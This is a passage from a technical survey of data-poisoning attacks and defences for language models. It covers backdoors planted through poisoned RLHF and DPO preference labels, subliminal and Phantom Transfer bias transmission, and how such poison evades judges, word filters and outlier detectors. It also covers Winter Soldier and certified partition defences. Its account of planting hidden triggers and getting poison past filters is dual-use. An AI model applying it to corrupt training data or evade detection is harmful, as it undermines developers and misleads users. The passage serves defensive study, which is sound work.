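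Souly and colleagues' result is compatible with both sides, because it concerns how much poison a base model needs to learn a behaviour and provides little evidence about how much of that behaviour a larger model keeps. They also argue that attacks get easier as models grow, because a larger training set gives attackers more places to plant the same number of documents, but they didn't test this. Their measurements are enough to show that a developer shouldn't rely on more clean text to dilute the poison.

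Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their largest one. But they extrapolate from three sizes to models orders of magnitude larger, and their side runs with 50,000 documents go against the trend, because the attack succeeded far more often against the 1.7-billion-parameter model than against the 4-billion one. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs at several rates and check which ones survive. If developers added the documents before filtering, the test would also measure the filter's recall, but only on poison they had thought of.

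## Preference data for reinforcement learning from human feedback

In the previous section's experiments, the poison came before post-training, which was clean. An attacker can also poison post-training data, in particular preference data, which consists of labelled pairs of answers. Hired raters supply many of the labels, but developers also download public datasets and collect ratings from their users. Several researchers have poisoned the harmlessness part of a dataset that Anthropic released in experiments. That part has only 42,537 pairs, so an attacker needs about 212 of them to control 0.5%.

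### From pairs to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with a reward model, which takes a question *x* and an answer *y* and returns a score *r*(*x*, *y*). Raters don't give scores, only choices, so developers need a rule that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = exp *r*(*x*, *a*) / [exp *r*(*x*, *a*) + exp *r*(*x*, *b*)] = *σ*(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*))

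The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, raters should split evenly. If *a* scores one point higher, 73% of raters should choose it, and if it scores two points higher, 88% should. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible.

The second stage trains the language model, which researchers call the policy, *π*. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) changes the policy to increase

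average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × KL(*π*, *π*₀)

Here *π*₀ is the model before this stage, KL measures how far the policy has drifted from it, and *β* sets the penalty for drifting.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. The policy that maximises the expression above gives each answer a probability proportional to *π*₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*). Solving for the reward gives *β* log[*π*(*y*|*x*)/*π*₀(*y*|*x*)], plus a term that is the same for every answer to the question and so drops out of any comparison. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes

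P(*a* preferred to *b*) = *σ*(*β* log[*π*(*a*|*x*)/*π*₀(*a*|*x*)] − *β* log[*π*(*b*|*x*)/*π*₀(*b*|*x*)])

With direct preference optimization (DPO), a developer can now train the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. An attacker's poison then has to survive only one round of training instead of two.

### Poison in the label

Suppose a user asks for a shortbread recipe and the model offers two good ones, one with nutmeg and one without. A rater paid by a nutmeg seller picks the one with nutmeg, as an honest rater who likes nutmeg would. A filter that scores only the text can't detect the bribe, because it gives the pair the same score whichever recipe the rater picks.

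Filtering on the label is difficult too, because honest labels are hard to predict. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, trained a reward model on Anthropic's clean harmlessness data. It predicted the raters' choice on 73% of new pairs, about as well as anyone had done on that dataset. A developer could use such a model as a filter, dropping every pair whose label differs from the model's prediction. If an attacker had flipped 5% of the labels at random, the filter would have a recall of about 73% and a false-positive rate of about 27%. It would delete some 1,550 flipped pairs and 10,900 honest ones, and poison would still make up 1.9% of the rest. The developer would also need trusted pairs to train the filter on.

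The developer also cannot simply drop pairs that contain harmful text. As Rando and Tramèr point out, this kind of dataset is supposed to contain harmful requests so that the model can learn to refuse them.

### Two rounds of training

Rando and Tramèr studied an attacker who works as a rater, writing questions and labeling the answers. The attacker wanted a backdoor that would make the model comply with any harmful request containing a trigger. The table shows the results for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the safer answer gets the higher score, so the attacker wants a low figure in the last column.

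| Pairs poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

About 212 poisoned preference pairs were enough to corrupt the reward model without noticeably lowering its accuracy on ordinary questions. Corrupting the finished policy took about ten times as many. With one pass of PPO, the backdoor appeared only when 5% of the pairs were poisoned, in models of both 7 and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 3% was enough when PPO ran for two passes or when the attacker concentrated on one harmful topic, though the single-topic backdoor worked mostly on that topic.

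The attacker can't choose or label the answers that the policy writes during the second stage, which probably explains part of the difference. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF is resistant to wrong labels in general because it has to cope with raters who often disagree. They think 5% may be impractical for a real attacker.

They used no filter and assumed that nobody checked the labels, so all of this resistance came from the training procedure. They also assumed that the developer uses the same questions in both stages. A developer who uses different questions in each stage would presumably be harder to attack.

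### Poison that praises a company

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who adds new pairs to a public dataset to make the model mention a chosen company or group, favourably or unfavourably, without any trigger. The poisoned pairs made up 1% of a dataset built from Reddit votes and 4.6% of Anthropic's helpfulness data.

On average, the poisoned reward models scored the planted answers above the answers that raters had preferred in 80% to 95% of test pairs, and their accuracy on clean pairs didn't fall. The researchers then had the policy write 32 answers to each question and trained it on the one that the reward model scored highest. They counted the attack as successful if the planted opinion was becoming more frequent and appeared in at least 10% of answers. After three rounds, it had succeeded in 18 of 24 cases. In ten of the 12 cases where the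 planted opinion was favourable, that opinion appeared in at least 95% of answers. A developer would soon notice a chatbot like that, and Baumgärtner and colleagues concede that the attack can be too aggressive.

They also call the poison difficult to detect because the planted answers closely resemble the originals in wording and meaning, but they didn't test a filter. That resemblance would hinder an outlier detector, though a filter that counts names across the whole dataset might catch the poison. In one similar experiment, a carmaker's name appeared 56 times in the preferred answers of 160,800 clean pairs, and 3% poison would add about 4,800 more mentions.

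They suggest taking the data for different training stages from different sources. In their attack, they poisoned both the reward model's training data and the example answers that the policy imitated beforehand. When they rescored the poisoned policy's answers with a clean reward model, the clean model rarely picked the planted answers until these made up most of the candidates.

### Filters against poisoned DPO

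Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, used the harmlessness data to train three models of about 7 billion parameters with DPO. When they chose pairs at random, they had to poison 4% to 5% of the data to implant a backdoor, about as much as with PPO. Poisoning 0.5% was enough to have an effect when the attacker could first train the same model on clean data and see which pairs influenced it most.

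The size of the effect depended on how long training lasted. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the average was 3.42 with the chosen 0.5% and 2.26 with a random 0.5%. After two passes, the averages were nearly the same, at 2.09 and 1.99. The attacker also has to know which model the developer will train, because the most influential pairs for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for the other two models.

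Pathmanathan and colleagues then tried three kinds of filter on data with 5% poison. Spectral signatures didn't separate poisoned pairs from clean ones. Neither did clustering the pairs by gradient, which is the direction in which each pair pushes the model during training. The third kind, loss-based filtering, relies on the idea that a wrong label contradicts the rest of the data, so the trained model should fit it badly, giving it a high loss. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison under all three of the attacker's selection methods. Removing the 10% with the *lowest* loss caught about 60% of the poison selected by the most effective method, but did poorly against the other two.

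The poison probably had low loss because a backdoor gives the model one simple rule that fits every poisoned pair. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) supports this explanation. After DPO on data with 10% poison, both models tested gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative in nearly all the poisoned training pairs. Honest disagreements between raters follow no such rule, so a filter that removes high-loss pairs is likely to remove many of these disagreements instead of the poison.

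The one filter that clearly reduced an attack comes from *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), which poisoned 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters, mostly through DPO. In one set of attacks, 3% poison was meant to make the models insert a name when the trigger was present. The average success rate ranged from under 1% to 82% across models and did not vary consistently with size. In another set, 5% poison made answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness. For these attacks, Fu and colleagues reversed the labels of pairs whose answers were about equally good overall, to make the reversals hard to notice.

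Their filter keeps only the tenth of the data with the highest scores for following instructions. On the study's scale, it cut the loss of helpfulness from 48.0 to 8.4 points in one model and from 50.2 to 6.4 in another. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from detecting poisoned pairs, because Fu and colleagues don't report how much of the poison the filter caught or compare the filter with random deletion. Keeping a random tenth of the data would have reduced the number of poisoned pairs from 3,098 to about 310. The filter also throws away nine tenths of a dataset that is expensive to collect.

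Fu and colleagues found that the frequency of a planted name grew roughly exponentially with the share of poisoned data, and they treat this as a warning about small amounts of poison. It could also mean that imperfect filters are useful. On their fitted curve for one name and one model, removing half the poison from a dataset that is 3% poisoned would cut mentions of the name by almost 90%. But the curves are rough: for another model, the curve predicts the name in about 6% of answers at 3% poison, while the main experiment found it in 65%.

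None of these attackers designed the poison around the filters that the researchers tried. The filter failures in Pathmanathan and colleagues' tests are therefore strong evidence against those filters, but the filtering that worked in *PoisonBench* may still fail against an adaptive attacker. The newer *SAFER* (2025) instead looks for suspect labels by examining the features that a reward model has learned. It also cites an earlier attack that flipped only 0.3% of the labels and got past conventional defences.

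### Ratings from ordinary users

A developer knows who its hired raters are, but anyone with an account can rate a chatbot's answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) considers an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the answers. Such an attacker can only encourage or discourage things that the model already does, but ratings given in narrow, contrived conversations still changed how the model answered in ordinary ones. A few hundred examples had a measurable effect, which persisted when the researchers mixed in harmless feedback.

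Here the developer's own model wrote the text, so checking its source would reveal nothing wrong. A filter could reasonably concentrate on conversations that look odd, as the contrived ones might. But people use chatbots for all sorts of odd things, so dropping every strange conversation would remove a lot of honest feedback.

### Checking the rater

Since the text reveals so little, a developer may do better to limit what each rater can do. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that an attacker who could flip labels but not add a trigger to the question had to poison about 25% of the data, even when choosing the most influential pairs. Keeping raters from altering questions, or checking whether they have, therefore forces this kind of attacker to poison far more data. It wouldn't help in Rando and Tramèr's setting, where raters write the questions themselves.

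Asking several people to label the same pair also helps, although using three raters triples the number of labels the developer pays for. Rando and Tramèr note that in Anthropic's dataset a single person wrote each question and ranked the answers. Suppose two more raters label every pair, the majority decides, and an honest rater picks the safer answer 75% of the time. The attacker's label wins only if at least one of the other two raters agrees with it, which happens in 44% of cases (1 − 0.75²). A poison share of 5% falls to about 2.2%, and the rest of the attacker's pairs now train the model to ignore the trigger. If honest raters picked the safer answer 95% of the time, the attacker would win only 10% of the votes. Disagreement among honest raters may make RLHF resistant to wrong labels, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to win a vote.

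Agreement between raters is less useful when honest raters share the attacker's bias. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises RankPoison, an attack in which a malicious rater flipped labels so that the model wrote noticeably longer answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that the longer answer was already preferred in 59% of the clean pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 62% in the Reddit data, so a rater who slightly favoured longer answers would look quite normal.

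A limit on how many labels each person can contribute doesn't depend on what the poison looks like. If nobody can supply more than 0.1% of the pairs, poisoning 5% of them takes at least 50 raters. Recruiting that many hired raters would be difficult and risky for an attacker. User accounts are much easier to get, and an attacker needs only 30 of them to submit 300 ratings at ten ratings each.

### Random errors and chosen errors

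Some methods come with proofs that they tolerate wrong labels, but the proofs differ in who decides which labels are wrong. One method, rDPO, assumes that chance does. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed it in 2024. Let *L*(*a*, *b*) be the DPO loss on a pair whose label says that *a* is better than *b*, and let *ε* be the probability that a label is wrong. The developer trains on the corrected loss

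[(1 − *ε*) *L*(*a*, *b*) − *ε* *L*(*b*, *a*)] / (1 − 2*ε*)

If *a* really is better, this is the loss with probability 1 − *ε*. With probability *ε*, the label is wrong and *a* and *b* swap places in the loss. Averaging over the two cases cancels the *L*(*b*, *a*) terms and leaves exactly *L*(*a*, *b*), so on average the developer is training on the correct labels.

The cancellation requires errors to be equally likely on every pair. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 pairs mention a blue teapot, and the merchant flips exactly those. The error rate is 1% overall but 100% for the teapot pairs, and a correction for 1% random errors does almost nothing about it. When Fu and colleagues tried rDPO against a backdoor, the average success was 28.6 points, compared with 30.0 for ordinary DPO. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), work on unreliable preference labels has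 typically dealt with random errors rather than an attacker who chooses which comparisons to corrupt.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who can choose any *K* of the *N* labels to flip. They believe their DPO methods are the first built to withstand such an attacker. Like the certificates for linear classifiers, their proof relies on a simple model. A fixed procedure turns each question *x* and answer *y* into a list of features *ψ*(*x*, *y*), and the policy gives the answer a probability proportional to exp(*θ* · *ψ*(*x*, *y*)), where *θ* is the list of weights that training adjusts.

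Let *v* be the difference between the feature vectors of the two answers in a pair. Flipping the label changes that pair's gradient by *βv*, whatever the model's weights are. The developer can therefore calculate the size of this change, *s* = *β*‖*v*‖, for each pair before training. This size is the same whether or not the attacker has already flipped the pair, because a flip only reverses the sign of *v*.

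Their filter, Trim-K, removes the *K* pairs with the largest *s* and doesn't try to work out which labels are false. With the pairs in order from the largest *s* to the smallest, the average gradient on the filtered data differs from the average on the full clean data by at most

(*s*₁ + … + *s*_K + *K* *s*_{K+1}) / *N* + *K* *s*_{K+1} / (*N* − *K*)

The first part is the harm from deleting honest pairs, and the second is the effect of any flips that remain. The limit holds for every choice of *K* labels, as a certificate requires. With further assumptions, it also limits how far the attack can move the finished policy.

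This formula doesn't show that the filter helps. In ordinary DPO with no filter, each flip shifts the average gradient by at most *s*/*N*, so *K* flips shift it by at most (*s*₁ + … + *s*_K)/*N*, which is never more than the limit for Trim-K. A tighter limit might favour the filter, but the developer would need the clean labels to calculate it. Yang and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't rank methods.

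The case for the filter therefore rests on experiments. As a deliberately severe test, Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in 160,000 pairs and measured the distance between the resulting policy and one trained on clean data. When they flipped the pairs with the largest *s*, filtering reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. But the filter deletes those pairs, so an attacker who knew about it would have no reason to choose them. A second attack steered the policy towards a chosen target. The filter, together with an extra penalty for drifting, gave a distance of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. When the attacker flipped fewer labels, the loss of clean data and the bias from the penalty could outweigh the benefit.

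The proof doesn't extend to a full language model, whose features change during training. It also covers only flipped labels, not the triggers that Rando and Tramèr's rater added to questions or the new pairs in *Best-of-Venom*. The developer also has to guess *K*. If the attacker flips more than *K* labels, the guarantee no longer applies, and if *K* is too high, the filter needlessly deletes good data.

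## Poisoned datasets in which no single example looks wrong

A bribed rater still has to mark the recipe with nutmeg as the better one, so each poisoned pair teaches the planted preference directly. Poisoned data can also teach a preference without mentioning its subject. Suppose a chatbot that strongly favors nutmeg writes 10,000 bread recipes, and someone deletes every recipe that mentions nutmeg. A second model trained on the rest may still pick up the preference, and a filter that searches the recipes for nutmeg will find none.

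### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found an effect like this, which they called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They deleted any output that mentioned the trait, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student then chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Teachers with a general tendency to behave badly also passed it on through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

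Gisler, He and Qiu repeated the experiment with ordinary English. Their teacher, a small version of GPT-4.1 instructed to love a certain animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. Another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed hints of the animal. Students trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases named the dolphin 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher, and the eagle 11.1 points more often. The difference was under three points for the wolf and the elephant, and for the owl it could have been chance.

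Gisler and colleagues then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins. The paraphrases kept the insults, but the students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Anyone checking this dataset for bias would have concluded that it was biased against dolphins. The researchers can't rule out that their checks missed small differences in meaning, and no human checked that the paraphrases were faithful.

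An attacker who wanted to use subliminal learning would face two obstacles. First, it works mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model. Draganov and colleagues report that the effect almost vanished when Cloud's team trained a Qwen model on text from GPT-4o. Second, it usually requires tens of thousands of separately generated examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

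### Why unrelated text can carry a preference

Researchers first looked for the signal in particular numbers. As Blank, Bhatia and colleagues recount in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), one group proposed that a model accidentally links some numbers to some animals, so making a number more likely also makes the linked animal more likely. Another group left those numbers out of the training data, but the student still acquired the preference. That group traced the signal to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers.

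Blank and colleagues wanted to know how the student turns this signal into a preference. While a language model reads a prompt *x*, its layers produce long lists of numbers, *h*(*x*). An instruction to love cats shifts these lists, on average, by

*v* = average over *x* of [ *h*(cat instruction, *x*) − *h*(neutral instruction, *x*) ]

Researchers call *v* a steering vector because adding it to the model's activations changes the model's behaviour much as the instruction would. Training a student on the teacher's number lists shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When Blank and colleagues cancelled *v* while the teacher was writing, the students picked up almost no preference for cats. When they replaced the instruction with *v*, the students did pick up the preference.

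On this account, *v* affects everything the teacher writes. It adds praise of cats to text about animals and slightly shifts which numbers come next in a list. A filter can remove the praise, but the shift in the numbers remains, and the student can imitate that shift by learning *v*, which also gives it the preference for cats. The shift differs from one kind of model to another, which would explain why the preference rarely passes between them. For four of 16 animals, adding *v* by hand had no effect, and students didn't learn a preference for any of those four. Blank and colleagues don't claim that *v* explains everything, since cancelling the student's own vector removed more than half of the preference but not all of it.

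The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The preference passed on best with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. A Qwen model named the wolf in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% of answers when given the same standard opening instruction as in training, and in 13% without it. Blank and colleagues also found no effect when they trained all the weights. A developer who trains all the weights may therefore be fairly safe from the number-list version, though other settings might bring the effect back.

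Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, give a more general explanation, which doesn't need a shared starting model. Let *p* be a prompt, *r* a response and *s* an instruction that would produce some behaviour, such as answering in Spanish. They start from a regularity that earlier work had measured in language models:

log P(*r* | *s*, *p*) ≈ *ψ*(*p*, *r*) · *φ*(*s*)

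Here *ψ* turns a training example into a list of numbers, and *φ* does the same for an instruction. Subtracting the same expression with no instruction (∅) gives

log P(*r* | *s*, *p*) − log P(*r* | *p*) ≈ *ψ*(*p*, *r*) · (*φ*(*s*) − *φ*(∅))

If the result is positive, the instruction makes the response more likely, and training on that response moves the model slightly towards the behaviour. For most examples the result is close to zero but not exactly zero, even when the example has nothing to do with the behaviour. A dataset made up mostly of examples with small positive results can therefore teach the behaviour.

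Quantity matters because the planted pushes add up while the random ones largely cancel. Suppose each example pushes the model by 0.01 towards the planted behaviour and by 1 in a random direction. Over 10,000 examples, the planted pushes total 100 and the random ones also come to about 100. Over 40,000 examples, the planted pushes total 400 and the random ones about 200.

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the idea on existing preference datasets by choosing which examples to keep, without writing or altering any. From a dataset with no Spanish in it, they picked a subset that made a model answer in Spanish, and such effects carried over to other families of models. Recall has no clear meaning for data like this, because the manipulation is in the selection rather than in any individual example.

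MIT lecture notes on this theory suggest that such data strengthen tendencies the model already has and don't convey anything entirely new. If that is right, an attacker can't plant just any behaviour this way.

### Phantom Transfer, with the defender told everything

Draganov and colleagues built Phantom Transfer to work between different models. It uses Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 ordinary instructions for training assistants, instead of number lists. The teacher, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, gave very short answers while favouring one of four targets: Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The researchers say they chose these targets arbitrarily. They then deleted answers that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it.

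They fine-tuned four students (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B) on the remaining answers. They then asked each student for its favourite religion, leader, president or country in 50 different wordings and counted how often it named the target. The average over all 32 combinations of teacher, student and target was 51%, compared with 0.25% for students of the same teachers without the bias. Answers from Gemma worked on GPT-4.1, so the teacher and student no longer had to share a starting model. The clearest failure came with GPT-4.1 as the teacher and Stalin as the target, where the success rate was at most 2%, perhaps because GPT-4.1 refused to play the role.

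The study tests 11 defences, including deleting a random tenth of the data as a baseline. A word-frequency filter and a language-model judge each came in a basic and an informed version. The others were paraphrasing, activation clustering, spectral signatures, two other outlier detectors, and a classifier trained on labelled samples of the same poison. The informed judge was given the target, the method, the teacher, and examples of what a biased answer might look like. The table shows recall on the answers Gemma wrote.

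| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Word frequency, informed | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Judge, basic | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Judge, informed | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

The informed judge missed no poisoned examples in the older Hitler and Israeli-dishes datasets, and even the basic filters caught every example of an older backdoor with a fixed trigger word. The basic word filter flagged 3.6% of clean short answers. The basic judge flagged 7.8% of them, a larger share than it flagged of the poisoned answers.

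The attacker had already run much the same filter, which helps explain the low recall. To delete the revealing answers, Draganov and colleagues had the model that later served as the judge rate each answer three times for any sign of favouring the target, and they kept only those that scored zero every time. This put them in the position of an attacker who can run the filter before publishing. The informed judge then searched through the answers that were left. More importantly, the answers that passed still changed the students.

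### What filtering and paraphrasing changed

The next table gives attack success rates for Gemma's answers, averaged over the four students.

| Target | No defence | Random tenth deleted | Informed word filter | Informed judge | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 63% | 63% | 61% | 55% | 41% |
| Reagan | 82% | 82% | 81% | 72% | 50% |
| Stalin | 25% | 36% | 36% | 26% | 16% |
| United Kingdom | 34% | 42% | 34% | 38% | 37% |
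| Average | 51% | 56% | 53% | 48% | 36% |

The average rose by five points when a random tenth of the poison was deleted, although that shouldn't make the poison stronger. For OLMo-2 and Stalin, the rate rose from 2% to 35%. Draganov and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per combination, so a single figure may be off by tens of points, and the differences between the first four columns of results are hard to distinguish from chance.

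When Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer, the attack's success rate was lower than after random deletion in 15 of the 16 combinations of student and target. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the student, paraphrasing cut the rate from 76% to 24% for Reagan, from 65% to 22% for Stalin and from 66% to 32% for Catholicism, although the rate rose from 46% to 52% for the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which seems too harsh, because a defence that removes about a third of an attack's effect and requires no knowledge of the attack is worth having. But a developer couldn't rely on it, since students trained on the paraphrased data still named the target in 36% of answers.

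It isn't clear why paraphrasing works only partly. One possible reason is that many of the answers are only a word or two long, which leaves little to change. Some of the bias may also lie in the choice of content, such as which two drinks an answer lists, and a faithful paraphrase preserves that choice. Graf and colleagues saw something similar with the product claims in rewritten web pages. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, a biased model did the paraphrasing and its paraphrases carried the preference, so a developer who cleans data this way needs to trust the model that rewrites it.

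Draganov and colleagues tried the other defences only on GPT-4.1 Mini. With the four outlier detectors, attack success rates ranged from 30% to 82%, compared with 46% to 76% without them. The classifier reduced the success rate for the Stalin target to 0% but left the rates for the other three targets between 34% and 56%.

### How far the result reaches

Every answer in the main datasets came from the biased teacher, so an informed defender could simply discard the whole dataset, an option the recall figures don't reflect. Sorting good examples from bad matters only when the data are mixed. The backdoor version, in which the student favours one target when the question mentions another, used 25,000 poisoned examples and 25,000 clean ones. The backdoor survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing, but it worked much less well when the researchers swapped the two targets.

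Diluting the poisoned examples with clean ones weakens the attack. In tests with Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000, so the percentage mattered rather than the count. In the 250-document result, the count mattered instead. A likely reason for the difference appears in a comment under *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a blog post by Draganov's team. Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so it doesn't undo a backdoor, but it contains many ordinary opinions that counteract a general preference.

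Phantom Transfer is a poor way to attack pretraining because an attacker would have to supply a large share of the corpus. It is a more realistic threat to a developer who downloads a fine-tuning dataset that one unknown model wrote. Adding clean data would help, but the developer needs enough of it from a source they trust.

The type of question also matters. A student trained on 5,000 answers to open-ended requests, such as one for a story, named Catholicism more than half the time. With as many answers to less open questions, the rate stayed below 20%. Open-ended requests presumably leave more room for the teacher's bias to affect its answers.

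The attacker also cannot choose just any target. Draganov and colleagues tested 30 public figures as targets on three sizes of Gemma. In the largest model, 11 of the 30 gained ten points or more, among them Albert Einstein, Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela. Five, including Pablo Picasso and George Orwell, gained nothing in any of the three models. Figures that the model already favored tended to gain more, at least in the smaller models, which fits the suggestion that such data strengthen existing tendencies.

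Planting a preference for a person, faith or country is also fairly mild. In a further experiment, poisoned data made a Llama model more likely to say that it was conscious (56%, against 16% after clean training) or superintelligent (100% against 10%), but these are still statements about itself in answer to a direct question. Nobody has shown that the method can plant an action like the one in Hu and colleagues' agents, and Draganov and colleagues didn't test goals such as making a model write worse code.

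The short answers limit the attack too, since a developer who wants full explanations wouldn't train on them. They may also have helped hide the bias, because a two-word answer gives a judge very little evidence. A developer might also notice that the poison lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on Gemma's clean answers and between 23% and 36% after training on the poisoned ones. GPT-4.1's poisoned answers lowered scores less, to between 56% and 63%, compared with 70% for its clean answers.

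Two gaps in the tests could matter in practice. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked harmless, but they didn't formally test whether human reviewers would spot a pattern. They also fine-tuned their open models with LoRA, so the results don't show whether training all the weights would stop Phantom Transfer as it stopped the number lists.

### Poison behind a secret, and poison without a clear mark

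Before Phantom Transfer, Xander Davies and colleagues (2025) described a basic limit of per-example filters. A request may have several equally acceptable, harmless answers, and the choice between them can carry information. Because each answer is acceptable on its own, a filter that reads one example at a time has no basis for rejecting it. The filter must treat a poisoned example the same way as an identical example from an honest writer. As the poison becomes more like what honest writers produce, the filter's recall must approach its false-positive rate.

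Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two of Davies and colleagues' datasets with harmless quiz questions, and a judge with the codebook separated them perfectly from ordinary examples. But the clean examples were plain quiz questions, whereas the encoded ones put the question inside an unusual kind of request, so the judge might have told them apart without the codebook. A harder test would have used innocent requests of the same unusual kind as the clean examples.

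The encoded datasets depend on a secret. A developer who learns it, whether from an informant, a seized computer or a careful look at a misbehaving model, can go back through the data and remove all of the poison. Phantom Transfer seems to have no such secret. Telling the judge the target, the method and the teacher raised the judge's average recall only from 0.7% to 3.1%. The team admits in its blog post that it doesn't know what the poison is and can't point to it in the data, even when it knows the target.

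Steering vectors are the best-supported explanation for the number lists, but they don't seem to explain it. When Draganov and colleagues produced data by adding a steering vector to the teacher, the teacher's answers openly praised the target, yet the students named the target or something close to it in at most 26% of their answers. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models of all kinds learn similar links between subtle wording and well-known people or places. That would fit Aden-Ali and colleagues' theory, but nobody has identified the links.

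Phantom Transfer's examples do contain a weak signal of their target, however. The classifier had to sort answers into five equally common kinds, clean answers and those poisoned for each of the four targets, and it got 40% right, compared with 20% for guessing. It was best at recognising the Stalin answers, and Stalin was the only target for which filtering stopped the attack. A signal this weak is little use for judging a single answer, but over thousands of answers it could provide strong evidence that a dataset favours a target.

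*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a method for putting a dataset's hidden trait into words. If a dataset favours a certain trait, an instruction to show that trait should make the data easier to predict, so SALVE searches for the instruction that does this best. It found the traits in preference data that researchers had selected with Aden-Ali and colleagues' method to make models flattering or misaligned. On randomly chosen data, it nearly always returned a bland instruction and a score close to zero. A developer could reject a dataset or its supplier if SALVE found a hidden trait, but the result wouldn't identify which examples to delete. A small amount of poison in a huge corpus might also be too diluted to detect.

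### A behaviour that the data never contain

A filter may also search for the planted behaviour itself, as the code scanners did with insecure lines. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that the behaviour needn't be in the data. The researchers wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained a model on their data without permission. The owner invents a secret prompt and response, both random strings, and publishes neither. The poison is other text, chosen because training on it changes the model's weights in roughly the same direction as training on the secret pair would.

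The researchers pretrained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poison. They then gave each model the secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among those it considered most likely. For the largest model, the probability of such a close match without the poison was about 1 in 10⁵⁵. This test is easier to pass than getting the model to write the secret response, but passing it is more than enough to prove ownership. Larger models learned the secrets more easily, and the poison still worked when the owner had prepared it with a model of a different size. The owner must know how the developer's model splits text into tokens, and the study didn't test whether the secrets survive post-training.

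A defender who searched this dataset for the secret response would find none of the poisoned examples, even if they knew the response exactly. But an ordinary quality classifier, not designed to detect this attack, labelled every poisoned example as low quality because the text is a jumble of unrelated words. Bouaziz and colleagues think a filter for hard-to-predict text would also catch it. The text would probably not survive Graf and colleagues' rewriting either.

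Phantom Transfer's answers look ordinary but have to make up much of the dataset, whereas Winter Soldier needs very little poison, but that poison is easy to spot. The quality classifier's perfect recall may not hold against an attacker who tries to evade it, because Bouaziz and colleagues made no attempt to get their text past a filter.

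## Defences with mathematical guarantees, and proofs that detection can fail

Another approach limits how much of the system poisoned data can reach, so it doesn't have to find the poison as a filter does. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits a training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote on every answer. An attacker then has to corrupt enough models to change the vote.

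### Counting the votes

A hash function turns each example into a number that determines which part the example joins. The number depends only on that example, so adding or removing others doesn't change where it goes. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random numbers used in training. Inserting one example therefore changes only one part, which affects one model and at most one vote.

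The worst an attacker can do with that vote is move it from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the leader has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the answer survives any

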